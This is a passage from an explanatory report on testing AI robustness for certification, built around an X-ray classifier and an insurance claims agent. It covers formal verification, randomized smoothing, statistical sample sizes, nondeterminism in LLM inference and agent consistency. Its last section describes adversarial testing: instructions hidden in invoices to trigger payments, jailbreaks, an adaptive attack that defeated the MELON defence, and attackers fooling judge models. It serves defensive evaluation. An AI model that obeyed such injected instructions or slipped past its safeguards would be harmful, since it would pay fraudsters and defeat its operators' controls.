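| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image classifier, VGG-16 | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
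| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |

In some of the 18 VGG-16 questions, only a single pixel can change, which leaves most of the network's behaviour fixed. The VGG-16 row is therefore weak evidence that tools can now verify networks with 138 million parameters, though a supplier might quote it that way. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but far harder to verify, because every pixel can change and because transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain functions that are harder to analyse than ReLU.

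The percentages are also a poor guide to results on ordinary images. For several benchmarks, the organisers of the test set removed images that a simple method could verify, to keep the contest interesting. For the transformers, they also removed most images with a known counterexample. This makes it hard to interpret the result of a tool called ACT, which returned "proven" for all 200 transformer questions, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not expose unsound tools. ACT settled only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 questions and received ten penalties elsewhere, so an attester should seek independent confirmation before relying on its perfect transformer score.

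Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it for that purpose, but this lowers its accuracy. One benchmark uses image classifiers trained in this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. With ε = 2/255, one network classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% were both correct and robust. For another 6.6%, it reached no result within 1,000 seconds per image. With ε = 8/255, the corresponding figures for the same type of network were 57.2% and 35.5%. Networks trained only for accuracy classify more than 95% of these photographs correctly. A hospital would be unlikely to accept such a loss of accuracy for protection against changes of a few brightness levels, unless it seriously expected someone to manipulate its X-rays.

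### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works for networks of any size because it never examines the weights. The vendor builds a new classifier g around the original f. To classify an X-ray, g adds random noise to every pixel and runs f on the result. It repeats this many times and returns the class that f chose most often. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If f chooses the top class with a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, then the class that g returns cannot change within the radius

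```
R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)
```

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and about 1.5 for p = 0.933. R is a Euclidean distance, so it limits the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, not the change to each pixel.

The formula comes from the worst case. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that, among all classifiers with a given p, the one whose majority vote is easiest to change divides the space of images with a flat boundary. If x lies at distance R from that boundary, a noisy copy lands on the same side as x with probability p = Φ(R/σ). Moving x by less than R keeps it on that side, where most of its noisy copies still land, so the majority vote stays the same.

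Nobody knows the true p, so the vendor estimates a lower limit for it from samples. If all n samples give the same class, the limit at 99.9% confidence is the value for which p^n = 0.001, since a smaller p would produce a unanimous result less than once in a thousand trials. For σ = 0.5 this gives:

| Samples, all with the same class | Lower limit p | Radius R |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
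| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of samples adds less to the radius than the one before. To reach 3.2, the vendor would need almost 90 billion unanimous samples. If 10 of 1,000 samples disagree, the radius falls from 1.23 to about 0.99. The vendor should choose the candidate class from a separate, earlier set of samples, because choosing and testing it on the same set makes the limit too optimistic.

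Whether 1.60 is a large radius depends on the attack. On an X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels, changing every pixel by the same amount d gives a distance of 512d, so the certificate covers uniform changes of up to about 0.003 per pixel, which is less than one brightness level. But it also covers an attack that turns any two pixels from black to white. Noise with σ = 0.5 is severe for brightness values between 0 and 1 and could easily hide a hairline fracture. A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same p, but the added noise hides more of the image, so f is wrong more often.

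The certificate covers g, not f. The classifier f may misclassify an image that differs from x by one level in one pixel. If such images are rare enough, random noise almost never produces one, so p stays close to 1 and the vote of g is unaffected. If a vendor certifies g but sells f to save computing time, the certificate doesn't apply to its product. The manifest therefore has to include σ, the number of samples and the code that counts the votes. Even then, the formula describes the vote that infinitely many samples would produce. The hospital's server takes perhaps 1,000, so it can occasionally return a different class when the vote is close.

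### Where certificates stop

A local certificate covers only inputs close to the one tested. Suppose a classifier flags 940 of 1,000 urgent test X-rays, and a tool checks whether each flag survives when every pixel changes by at most one brightness level (ε = 1/255). The tool proves that 700 keep their flag, finds counterexamples for 150 and runs out of time on 90. The vendor can then report that between 70% and 79% of the urgent test images are both flagged and robust. Even two X-rays of the same person taken a minute apart differ by more than one brightness level in most pixels, so no certificate from the test set will cover a new image.

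AESIA suggests getting round this drawback by making the local tests as extensive as possible. More test images give a better estimate of how often new images will be robust, but that estimate is still statistical, even though the result for each test image is proved. If the hospital can wait a minute or two, it could also run the verifier on each new X-ray as it arrives. It would then know whether tiny changes to the image could alter that patient's flag, but not whether the flag is right.

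The chosen distance matters as much as the point. A limit of 1/255 per pixel excludes changes a radiologist would call trivial, such as a slightly brighter exposure or a patient who stands at an angle. ISO/IEC's example of a local property is that a car should still be classified as a car when the image is rotated by up to five degrees. Tools can prove properties of this kind if someone translates the movement into changes of the input, but the proven range may be very small. In a benchmark on indoor robots, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees, and the best tools settle 99 of 100 questions. Another benchmark puts a second network in front of the classifier to generate realistic distortions. Several tools solve all 72 of its questions, but a proof holds only for distortions that the second network can generate.

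Most verification methods also calculate as if numbers had unlimited precision, while the hospital's computer rounds. In the small network above, the exact minimum of m for ε = 0.49999 is 0.00002, so a rounding error of 0.0001 could reverse the result. VNN-COMP's organisers faced the same problem when checking counterexamples. They run each one on a fixed version of one program and accept it without a penalty if it misses the required output by at most 0.0001, but they do not let such a borderline case overturn another tool's proof. PyRAT, which placed third, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. With other tools, the attester can require the proven margin to exceed an allowance for rounding rather than just zero.

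After a move to new hardware, ISO/IEC require an assessment that must also cover, where applicable, the effect of performing the same operations in a different order. If the vendor compresses the weights from 16 bits to 4, rounding allowances are no longer enough, and the compressed network needs its own proof. The evidence should therefore include the hash of the file the tool examined, which is often an exported copy rather than the file the hospital runs.

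Finally, the verifier is software and can have bugs. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, received 94 penalties for incorrect results or missing counterexamples. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, finished second without a penalty. It could still have produced false proofs, because the organisers can usually expose one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. They hope to eventually require tools to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them. Until then, an attester can run two independently written tools on the same question and keep the files and version numbers with the evidence.

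### Certificates for language models

Letters to the claims agent have no natural ε, because changing one word can leave the meaning intact or reverse it, and a paraphrase may share no words with the original. Proving a property for all texts up to a certain length would mean covering an enormous number of them. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 10^47 texts of only ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that any sound verifier that can only query the model needs, in the worst case, about as many queries as there are texts. A verifier that also examines the weights may need fewer, but only if it has a compact description of the texts to cover, such as a grammar.

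The same paper argues against another possible solution, a general limit on how fast the model's output can change as its input changes. Such limits apply to the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, not to the text itself, and they become looser with every layer. They also prevent the model from focusing sharply on one token, which it must do to follow a rule such as "copy the policy number from line three".

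Some researchers certify parts of a language model instead. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. It proves statements about how attention, the mechanism that determines how much weight each token gives to others, behaves when the model's internal numbers vary slightly. For the first layer, it covered 480 cases (five text samples, 12 attention heads and eight positions in the text), taking about a second per sample, and it then extended the method to the second layer. The paper calls this model production-scale, but it is small by 2026 standards. More importantly, the guarantee can support a claim about what one layer attends to but not about the model's output, because ten more layers follow the second before GPT-2 produces a word.

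In the safeNLP benchmark, which takes a more practical approach, a language model turns a sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the list, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. For each sentence, the benchmark defines the smallest box containing the lists for a set of generated paraphrases and misspellings. The tools had to prove that the small network gives every point in the box the same class. The two best tools settled all 1,080 cases, but 61% of the answers were counterexamples, meaning points that the network classifies differently. A counterexample need not correspond to any real sentence, because the box also contains points between the paraphrases. A proof may not cover a new paraphrase, which can land outside the box. The insurer could still use such a network to filter suspicious letters, provided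 it treats the proof as covering only the filter and not the language model before or after it.

Stronger guarantees are possible when the attacker's options are few enough to list. Suppose a filter recognises a certain hidden instruction, and an attacker appends up to 20 meaningless tokens to disguise it. Erase-and-check, a method from 2023, runs the filter 21 times, with 0 to 20 tokens removed from the end, and rejects the text if any version looks harmful. One version is the original instruction, so the disguise must fail. But the guarantee doesn't cover an instruction that the filter misses even without the added tokens, or an attacker who rewrites the instruction.

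For one fixed letter, the supplier could run the claims agent on every whole-euro amount from 1 to 2,000 and inspect all 2,000 decisions. If the model's settings and arithmetic make each run repeatable, this is a complete proof of the agent's behavior for that letter and those amounts. It barely supports the claim that fraudsters succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts, because fraudsters write their own letters. The supplier has to support that figure with attack tests, and can reserve formal proof for the code that enforces the €2,000 limit.

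## Measuring robustness and stability by statistical tests

A proof establishes how a system behaves near one image or for one fixed letter. To estimate how often the system fails across its whole domain of use, an attester has to test a sample of cases. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) describes the approach of the inspection company TÜV Austria, which requires a statistical definition of the domain, minimum performance requirements based on risk, and a test of those requirements on independent samples from the domain.

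### The procedure in ISO/IEC 24029-3

ISO (2025) sets out a fuller procedure in the draft of part 3 of the 24029 series, dated 8 December 2025. The British standards body opened the same text for comment on 2 February 2026, as BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3 Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) records, and SFS's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3* gives 6 April as the end of the Finnish comment period. The requirements may have changed since, so an attester should look for a final edition and otherwise quote the date of the draft. For the X-ray classifier, the steps would be:

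1. Define the domain of use, here frontal chest images of adults from two models of machine.
2. List the perturbations the system should withstand, such as noise, a brighter exposure and a slight rotation, and justify the intensity of each.
3. Set a threshold for each perturbation and document the reasons.
4. Choose test images that are independent of the training images and represent the domain.
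5. Test each perturbation separately where possible, then in meaningful combinations.
6. Compare the result for each part of the domain with the threshold for that part.

Engineers can list the perturbations by analysing the domain or by working back from failures seen in practice. They need both, because a radiologist can predict that patients will move, but perhaps only a complaint will reveal that one hospital's software crops the images. If they can't justify a threshold at the outset, ISO allows them to set it after measuring a baseline during development, as long as they do so before verification.

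Testing combinations of perturbations can take many images. Six perturbations form 15 pairs, so testing each pair on 300 images takes 4,500. Testers can leave some pairs out because only "meaningful" combinations need testing. An old machine may well produce images that are both noisy and dark, so that pair deserves a test, but an image can't be both too dark and too bright.

ISO does not prescribe pass marks or sample sizes. Neither does *Statement 28*, part of an Australian government standard, which requires agencies to inject faults and test under extreme conditions. Two suppliers can therefore follow the same document and produce evidence of very different strength.

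### Four properties to test

Stability and sensitivity are the easiest of ISO's four properties to test, because a tester can change an input and compare the two outputs. Sensitivity allows the output to change within a limit. AESIA gives the example of an insulin pump whose dose must stay within the manufacturer's recommended range. AESIA's guide also describes stability as a controlled change in the output, which is close to what ISO calls sensitivity, so an attestation should state the permitted change as well as the name of the property.

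It is hard to make changes that don't affect the correct answer. To test a system that detects false police reports, AESIA proposes replacing 5% of the words in each report with random words from a general list. But if one of the replaced words is "not", a different answer may be correct. Someone should read a sample of the altered reports before counting any failures.

Relevance concerns which parts of the input influence the output. Suppose an analysis of the classifier shows that a flag depends mostly on a plastic tag in the corner of the X-ray rather than on the lungs. The flag may be correct and stable, but the classifier will probably make errors at a hospital that uses different tags. Relevance is hard to test because each analysis applies to one image and a person has to judge whether the influence is acceptable. ISO warns that generalising from such judgements amplifies the judge's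 bias. AESIA adds that two models can rely on different parts of the input and both be valid.

Reachability is even harder to test statistically. If the claims agent has ten possible actions at each of twelve steps, a trillion sequences might end in an unsigned payment above €2,000, and the rare dangerous one may depend on an unusual reply from a tool. ISO therefore recommends statistical methods for reachability only when the output space is small and the tester can try enough sequences. An agent that writes free text doesn't meet these conditions, which is another reason to enforce the payment limit in ordinary code.

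### Performance drop, failure rate and probability of violation

Different ways of expressing the results can give quite different impressions of the same classifier. The first two rows below use the earlier noise test on 1,000 urgent X-rays, and the third uses another invented result.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Are correct answers needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Share correct on normal images minus share correct on noisy ones | 94.0% − 93.8% = 0.2 points | Yes |
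| Failure rate | Share of images whose flag changes | 30 of 1,000, or 3% | No |
| Probability of violation | Estimated chance that random noise removes the flag from one image | 1 in a million | No |

Performance drop is useful when the tester cannot compare the same image before and after a change, such as a new machine. It is less precise when the two sets contain different patients. In the noise test, every image appears twice, and only the 30 whose results changed contribute to the uncertainty. The true drop could be as large as 1.1 points at 95% confidence. With separate sets of 1,000 patients and the same scores, it could be as large as about 2.0 points, because one set may contain harder cases. Where possible, the tester should use what ISO calls minimal pairs, which differ only in the property under test.

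The failure rate is usually the better measure of stability, since gains and losses can't cancel out. It also doesn't require a radiologist to label the images. This saves money, but without labels the test can't show whether the original flag was right.

Estimating the probability of violation is useful when failures are very rare. Ordinary random testing would need about three million trials without a failure to support a rate below one in a million. Multi-level splitting needs fewer. Suppose an image has a score of 0.90 and is no longer flagged if the score falls below 0.70. The tester tries random noise on the image, keeps the 10% of noise samples that lower the score most, and makes small random changes to them to find samples that lower it further. If six such rounds reach 0.70, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 samples per round and ten runs to adjust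 each, this takes about 60,000 runs.

The estimate is only as realistic as the simulated noise, and an attacker would not choose noise at random. ISO notes that these methods are not sound in the sense used for formal proofs.

Some measures are suitable only for comparing models. Separability metrics estimate the smallest change that could alter a network's decision, and curvature analysis measures how simple the shape of its outputs is. ISO says not to use either as an absolute assessment, so a supplier can cite them to argue that one version is more robust than another, but not that either version is robust enough. ISO also treats cross-validation, which trains and tests a model on different parts of the data, as a rough way to compare algorithms.

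ISO does not restrict entropy in the same way, although it probably should. Entropy is low when a model assigns nearly all its probability to one answer, and ISO takes low entropy as a sign of robustness. But a model can be confident and wrong, so an attester shouldn't accept low entropy as a sign of robustness without evidence that the model's answers are correct.

### How many X-rays are enough

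Suppose the requirement is that a specified amount of noise changes the flag on fewer than 1% of X-rays. Under ISO's rule, the classifier passes if its measured failure rate is below the threshold. A classifier with no failures on 100 images would pass, but one with a true failure rate of 2.9% would achieve that result in about one of every twenty tests. The attester should therefore require the upper confidence limit, rather than the measured rate, to be below the threshold.

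If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05:

```
n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

p = 0.01:    n ≥ 298.1,   so 299 cases
p = 0.001:   n ≥ 2,994.2, so 2,995 cases
```

A few failures do not rule out the claim, but they raise the number of cases needed:

| Failures found | Cases needed for "below 1%" | Cases needed for "below 0.1%" |
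|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |
| 3 | 773 | 7,752 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 10,511 |

A vendor is sometimes better off choosing a larger test than the smallest one allowed. A classifier with a true failure rate of 0.5% meets the requirement, but it has only a 22% chance of classifying 299 images without a failure. If the vendor plans from the start to test 1,049 images and allow five failures, the chance of passing rises to 57%, while a classifier that fails on 1% of images still has at most a 5% chance.

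These figures apply to the domain as a whole. If only 30 of the 299 images come from the second model of X-ray machine, the test supports only the claim that the failure rate for that model is below 9.5%. A hospital that owns only the second model should ask for a test on 299 images from it.

**Dependent cases.** Ten X-rays of one patient do not provide as much information as X-rays of ten patients, because a feature that causes one failure may cause the others too. As a rough rule, a sample with m images per patient is worth this many independent ones:

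```
effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)
```

Here ρ is the correlation between results for the same patient, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. With 300 images from 30 patients and ρ = 0.5, the effective number of images is about 55. Finding no failures then supports a failure rate below 5.3%, not 1%. The tester cannot estimate ρ from a test without failures, so would have to take it from earlier data. Using one image per patient and adding noise to it once is simpler. Creating ten noisy copies of each image would also produce correlated results.

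**Thresholds chosen afterwards.** Suppose the noise changes two of the 299 flags. The result supports a failure rate below 2.1%, so the classifier has not met the 1% requirement. If the vendor now announces a threshold of 2.5%, the classifier will pass. After four failures, the vendor could have announced 3.5% instead. The upper limit of 2.1% is still valid, but the hospital learns nothing from the "pass" because no result could have led to a fail. The vendor should report the missed threshold and the upper limit, and let the hospital decide whether it can accept 2.1%.

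Repeating the test until it succeeds has a similar effect. A classifier that fails on exactly 1% of images has about a 5% chance of passing one test of 299 images, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests. Extending a test also raises the chance of a false pass, from 5% to 7.6% if the vendor adds 174 images after a single failure and applies the limit for 473 images. An attester can prevent this by requiring the vendor to register a dated test plan before anyone runs the test.

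Testing many perturbations doesn't cause this problem if the classifier must pass all of them. A classifier that is inadequate for even one perturbation then has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so of passing overall. The problem arises when the vendor reports only the successful tests.

### Testing with changed data

The mix of cases can change even if every image is of a familiar kind. Suppose the classifier flags 640 of 667 urgent images from the first machine (96%) and 300 of 333 from the second (90%), or 940 of 1,000 overall. At a hospital that takes 80% of its X-rays on the second machine, we would expect it to flag about 91% (0.2 × 96 + 0.8 × 90). The hospital can calculate this without a new test, but only if the vendor publishes separate results for each machine.

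A third model of machine is outside the domain, so no such calculation works for it and the tester needs a new set of labelled images. This set can differ in size from the original and come from another source. ISO warns that the property under test should be the main difference between the two sets. If the images from the third machine also come from an intensive care unit, a drop in accuracy may be due to sicker patients.

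The vendor could instead have the software recognise an unfamiliar machine and leave its images for a radiologist. ISO accepts such organisational measures, but the tester then has to measure how reliably the software recognises images from unfamiliar machines. If it recognised all of 299 images from the third machine, the same calculation as before would support a miss rate below 1% for that machine, but not for a fourth.

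### Why the same letter can get two answers

Even at temperature 0, where a language model always chooses the most likely token, its answers to the same input may vary. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, compared two set-ups that used the same coding model at temperature 0. One included a simulated user that intervened only after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts should have given the same results in both set-ups. But 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one set-up and failed in the other.

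The remaining variation comes partly from rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each step rounds back down, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. The order changes from one run to the next because a server processes requests in batches, and the GPU divides up its sums differently depending on the batch size (*LLM-42*, 2026). The claims agent's answer to a letter can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

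Such differences are tiny and usually harmless. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, rounding can reverse their order, and the rest of the text may then diverge, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes. In some models, each token passes through only a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. *DiFR* (2025) points out that other requests in the same batch can influence which experts a token uses. Higher numerical precision reduces the variation but, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), does not guarantee identical results.

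Deterministic inference can provide that guarantee on fixed hardware and software. In September 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab described GPU programs that add numbers in the same order for every batch size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that this slows matrix multiplication by about 20%. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports an overhead of about 34% for a later, optimised version in the serving software SGLang. LLM-42 reduces the overhead when few requests need exact repetition. It generates text at full speed and, only for those requests, checks the text against a deterministic calculation and redoes any part that differs.

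Both methods depend on the type of GPU, so the manifest should specify it. With the model, software and device fixed, the supplier can check a rented model by rerunning a request once and confirming that the output is exactly the same. This is a much stronger check than comparing test letters statistically.

Deterministic inference does not make the agent more accurate, and it does not guarantee the same output if a letter contains one extra space. It also changes the risk from fraud. A letter that used to obtain a wrongful payment in one run out of ten will now obtain it either every time or never, and a fraudster who finds a letter that works can reuse it.

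### Counting repeated success

Researchers write pass^k for the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k runs, and pass@k for the probability that it succeeds in at least one. If an agent completes a task correctly in 90% of runs and the runs are independent, its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%, while its pass@8 is practically 100%. Pass@8 may be useful to a programmer who can pick the best of eight drafts, but pass^8 is more relevant to an insurer, because a correct decision on the next run doesn't reverse a wrongful payment.

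An average success rate of 90% over many tasks is harder to interpret because it is compatible with different values of pass^8, the probability that an agent succeeds in all eight runs of a task. If runs are independent, pass^8 is 43% when the agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, but 90% when it always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. The lowest possible value with this average is 43%.

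Real agents seem to fall between these extremes. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on tasks from operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. The average pass rate on the 32 easy tasks was 39.6%. If the agent had the same chance of passing every task, it would be expected to pass about 25 at least once and about two all three times. It actually passed 18 at least once and seven all three times, so it could do some tasks reliably and others hardly at all.

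A stable overall score can hide inconsistent results on individual test points. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one configuration of a coding agent five times, and its overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 100. But of the 32 test points, the agent passed 15 in every run, failed one in every run, and had mixed results on the other 16. A supplier that reported only the overall score would conceal this inconsistency.

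Confirming a small improvement between versions also takes many runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at programming tasks, using three models and two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools). The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues found that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs of the 500 tasks, and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36.

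### Consistency measured separately from accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, and ran each task five times. Temperature was 0 wherever the provider allowed users to set it. For a task that succeeds in a share p̂ of the runs, they calculate outcome consistency as

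```
C = (2p̂ − 1)²
```

and average it over all tasks. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. The measure is somewhat generous with so few runs. An agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average, not 0.

Outcome consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models often matched or exceeded larger ones. Overall reliability, which also includes robustness and how well an agent predicts its own success, improved only slightly over the two years, while accuracy rose steadily. The models handled injected faults such as timeouts well but differed widely in how they responded to a reworded instruction. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in the airline tasks, which is also worrying for an insurer. Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold per benchmark, and 26 tasks is a small sample, so these results are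 better evidence of a general problem than of any one model's rank.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, repeated identical requests and found that agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order, scoring 0.87 out of 1 on average. The values they gave to those tools were less consistent, at 0.69, and vague instructions lowered that score by 28% compared with structured ones. For the claims agent, those values include the amount and the bank account, so a test that only checks whether the agent called the payment tool would miss the most expensive differences.

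One objection to measuring stability separately is that a constant wrong answer is perfectly stable. The formula above gives full marks to an agent that fails every task five times. Consistent failure also occurs in practice. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) analysed 8,000 runs of four models and found accuracies of 82% to 87% on tasks where an agent behaved consistently, against 41% to 65% where it did not. On hard tasks, consistency no longer indicated correctness. Of 61 consistent combinations of task and model, 52 were scored as incorrect, and the paper treats about 70% of those as genuine errors.

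Measuring stability is useful, although stability alone is not enough. If the claims agent always misreads invoices with two tax rates, a tester can find the fault in one run and the insurer can send those invoices to a person. The tester needs cases with known correct answers to do this, because repeated runs alone won't reveal a constant mistake. If the agent misreads one invoice in ten at random, the insurer can't tell in advance which invoices to send to a person, but running the agent several times on each invoice and comparing the answers may catch the error.

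The insurer can cover both problems by requiring the agent to decide a letter correctly in all eight of eight runs. A letter then fails if any run is wrong, whether the agent gets it wrong every time or only occasionally. Each letter counts as one independent case, however many times it is run. The supplier could test 473 different letters eight times each, for 3,784 runs. If it planned that number in advance and at most one letter fails, the result supports the claim that fewer than 1% of such letters would receive at least one wrong decision in eight runs. This claim does not cover letters written to deceive the agent.

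## Testing against deliberate attack

The statistical tests described so far assume that the test cases resemble the cases the system will meet in use. A fraudster deliberately breaks this assumption. Suppose a letter can vary in five ways, such as its tone or the order of its paragraphs, with ten options for each, and the claims agent wrongly pays only one of the 100,000 possible letters. A tester who tries 1,000 letters at random has a 1% chance of finding it and will probably report, correctly, that the failure rate is below 0.3%. But if the fraudster can tell after each attempt whether a change brought the agent closer to paying, and each feature contributes separately, 50 attempts are enough to find the letter, and the fraudster then sends only that one.

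Security testers imitate such a fraudster with adaptive attacks, which they design or adjust with knowledge of the defence under test.

### What the attacker knows, can change and may spend

A test plan starts by specifying what the attacker knows. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how a change in the input affects the output. At the middle level, the attacker can only send inputs and see the model's score for each possible output. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the final output.

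Testers should get more information than a payment or a refusal, which is usually all a fraudster sees when writing to the claims agent, because a real attacker may know more. If the supplier built the agent on a model that anyone can download, the fraudster can practise on a copy with full access and send the insurer only the finished letter. Details of a defence can also leak through former staff. Nasr and colleagues measured how much such details help an attacker against MELON, a defence that runs the model a second time on a substitute task to expose hidden instructions. Their attack succeeded in 76% of cases without knowledge of the defence and in 95% with full knowledge, so secrecy gave only limited protection.

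Government testers sometimes get much deeper access than customers do. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had non-public access when it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including access to model variants that do not refuse requests.

The plan also lists what the attacker can change. An outsider controls the letter, the photographs, the invoice and any text the agent retrieves later, such as the name on a policy. The testers may change any of these but not the system prompt, because the security claim covers only attackers without access to the insurer's computers.

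The budget covers attempts, working hours, skill, money and computation. AI models have made a budget in working hours harder to interpret. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI spent five months preparing a simulated company network, and the model GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in just over five hours without human help. The network had no human defenders. The model also ran without its usual safeguards, so an ordinary fraudster can't simply rent the same capability. The testers should still use the best models they can get, and the plan should state how much computation those models may use. According to OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, the model's performance on cyber tasks in AISI's tests kept improving up to limits of 50 million and 100 million tokens per attempt.

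### Which attacks apply, and what counts as success

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, provide a taxonomy for the US standards institute NIST that helps testers avoid forgetting a class of attack. It sorts attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its subjects include evasion, data poisoning, breaches of privacy and abuse. For the two example systems, a plan might contain these tests:

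| Attack class | What the testers do | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alter the pixels of an urgent X-ray | The flag disappears although radiologists still see the urgent finding |
| Poisoning | Add mislabelled X-rays before a trial retraining | The new version misses images that carry a chosen mark |
| Data extraction | Question the claims agent about other customers | The agent reveals the address of a fictitious customer |
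| Prompt injection | Hide instructions in an invoice | A test account receives money that the policy does not cover |

Testing against poisoning needs its own set-up because testers can't poison the training of a finished version and have to repeat it with the poisoned data added. A supplier that rents its model can't do this, so it should state that its claim excludes poisoned training data and test only poisoning of the data that the agent retrieves. Leaving out training-data poisoning without comment would be risky. AISI wrote in October 2025 that its work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests such attacks may be easier than researchers had believed.

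The supplier and the testers should agree in advance on what counts as a successful attack, along with the threshold. Payment records show whether a wrongful payment took place. Free text is harder to judge, and many testers use another model to decide whether an answer is harmful. Nasr and colleagues warn that attackers can fool these models too, and they checked all their attacks by hand.

The testers stop when they have used up the budget, because the success rate can stay at zero for a week and then jump when a tester has a new idea. AISI has released a tool called optstop, which ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise or stable enough. That rule is sensible for measuring an average failure rate but would be a poor one for attack testing. After a first success, the testers should record how much of the budget it took and continue, since the supplier will fix that weakness and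 needs to know about the next one. If the supplier fixes it during the test, attempts made before the fix count only towards the earlier version.

### Why the number of attempts matters

The earlier figure of 63%, for 100 independent attempts at 1% each, comes from a general formula for k attempts that each succeed with probability p:

```
1 − (1 − p)^k

p = 0.001, k = 1,000:   1 − 0.999^1000 = 0.63
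```

An attack with a 0.1% chance of success on each try has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries. A supplier could describe the same agent as "99.9% resistant" or as "more likely than not to fail", depending on whether it counts one attempt or 1,000.

| Attempts | Success rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
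| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

The formula also shows how large a test must be. Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts and none succeeds. The upper limit for p at 95% confidence is 0.3%, and at that rate a fraudster who also makes 1,000 attempts would succeed with probability 95%. A test no larger than the attacker's own budget thus gives almost no assurance. To support the claim that a fraudster with k attempts has at most a 5% chance, the testers need this many attempts without a success:

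```
n = k × ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58 k
```

For a fraudster with 100 attempts, that makes about 5,840.

Real attempts are seldom independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal will succeed sooner than the formula predicts, while one who sends the same letter to a deterministic agent 1,000 times gains nothing after the first attempt. "Attempt" also needs a definition. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG, a well-known automatic attack, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to construct one short suffix, which a tester might count as one attack or as 256,000 queries.

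OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) handles the problem well for jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model give help that its developer forbids. It reports multi-turn test results for different attack budgets. With a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A buyer can then look up the result for the budget it expects its own attackers to have.

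### How adaptive attacks defeated published defences

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, typically against a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose automatic attack with little computing power. Each new attack repeatedly proposed texts, scored the system's responses, and used the best texts to propose more. In one version, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write the attacks. In another, a language model suggested changes to the best texts found so far. They also tried attacks computed from the model's weights, and ran an online competition with over 500 participants. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work.

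| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
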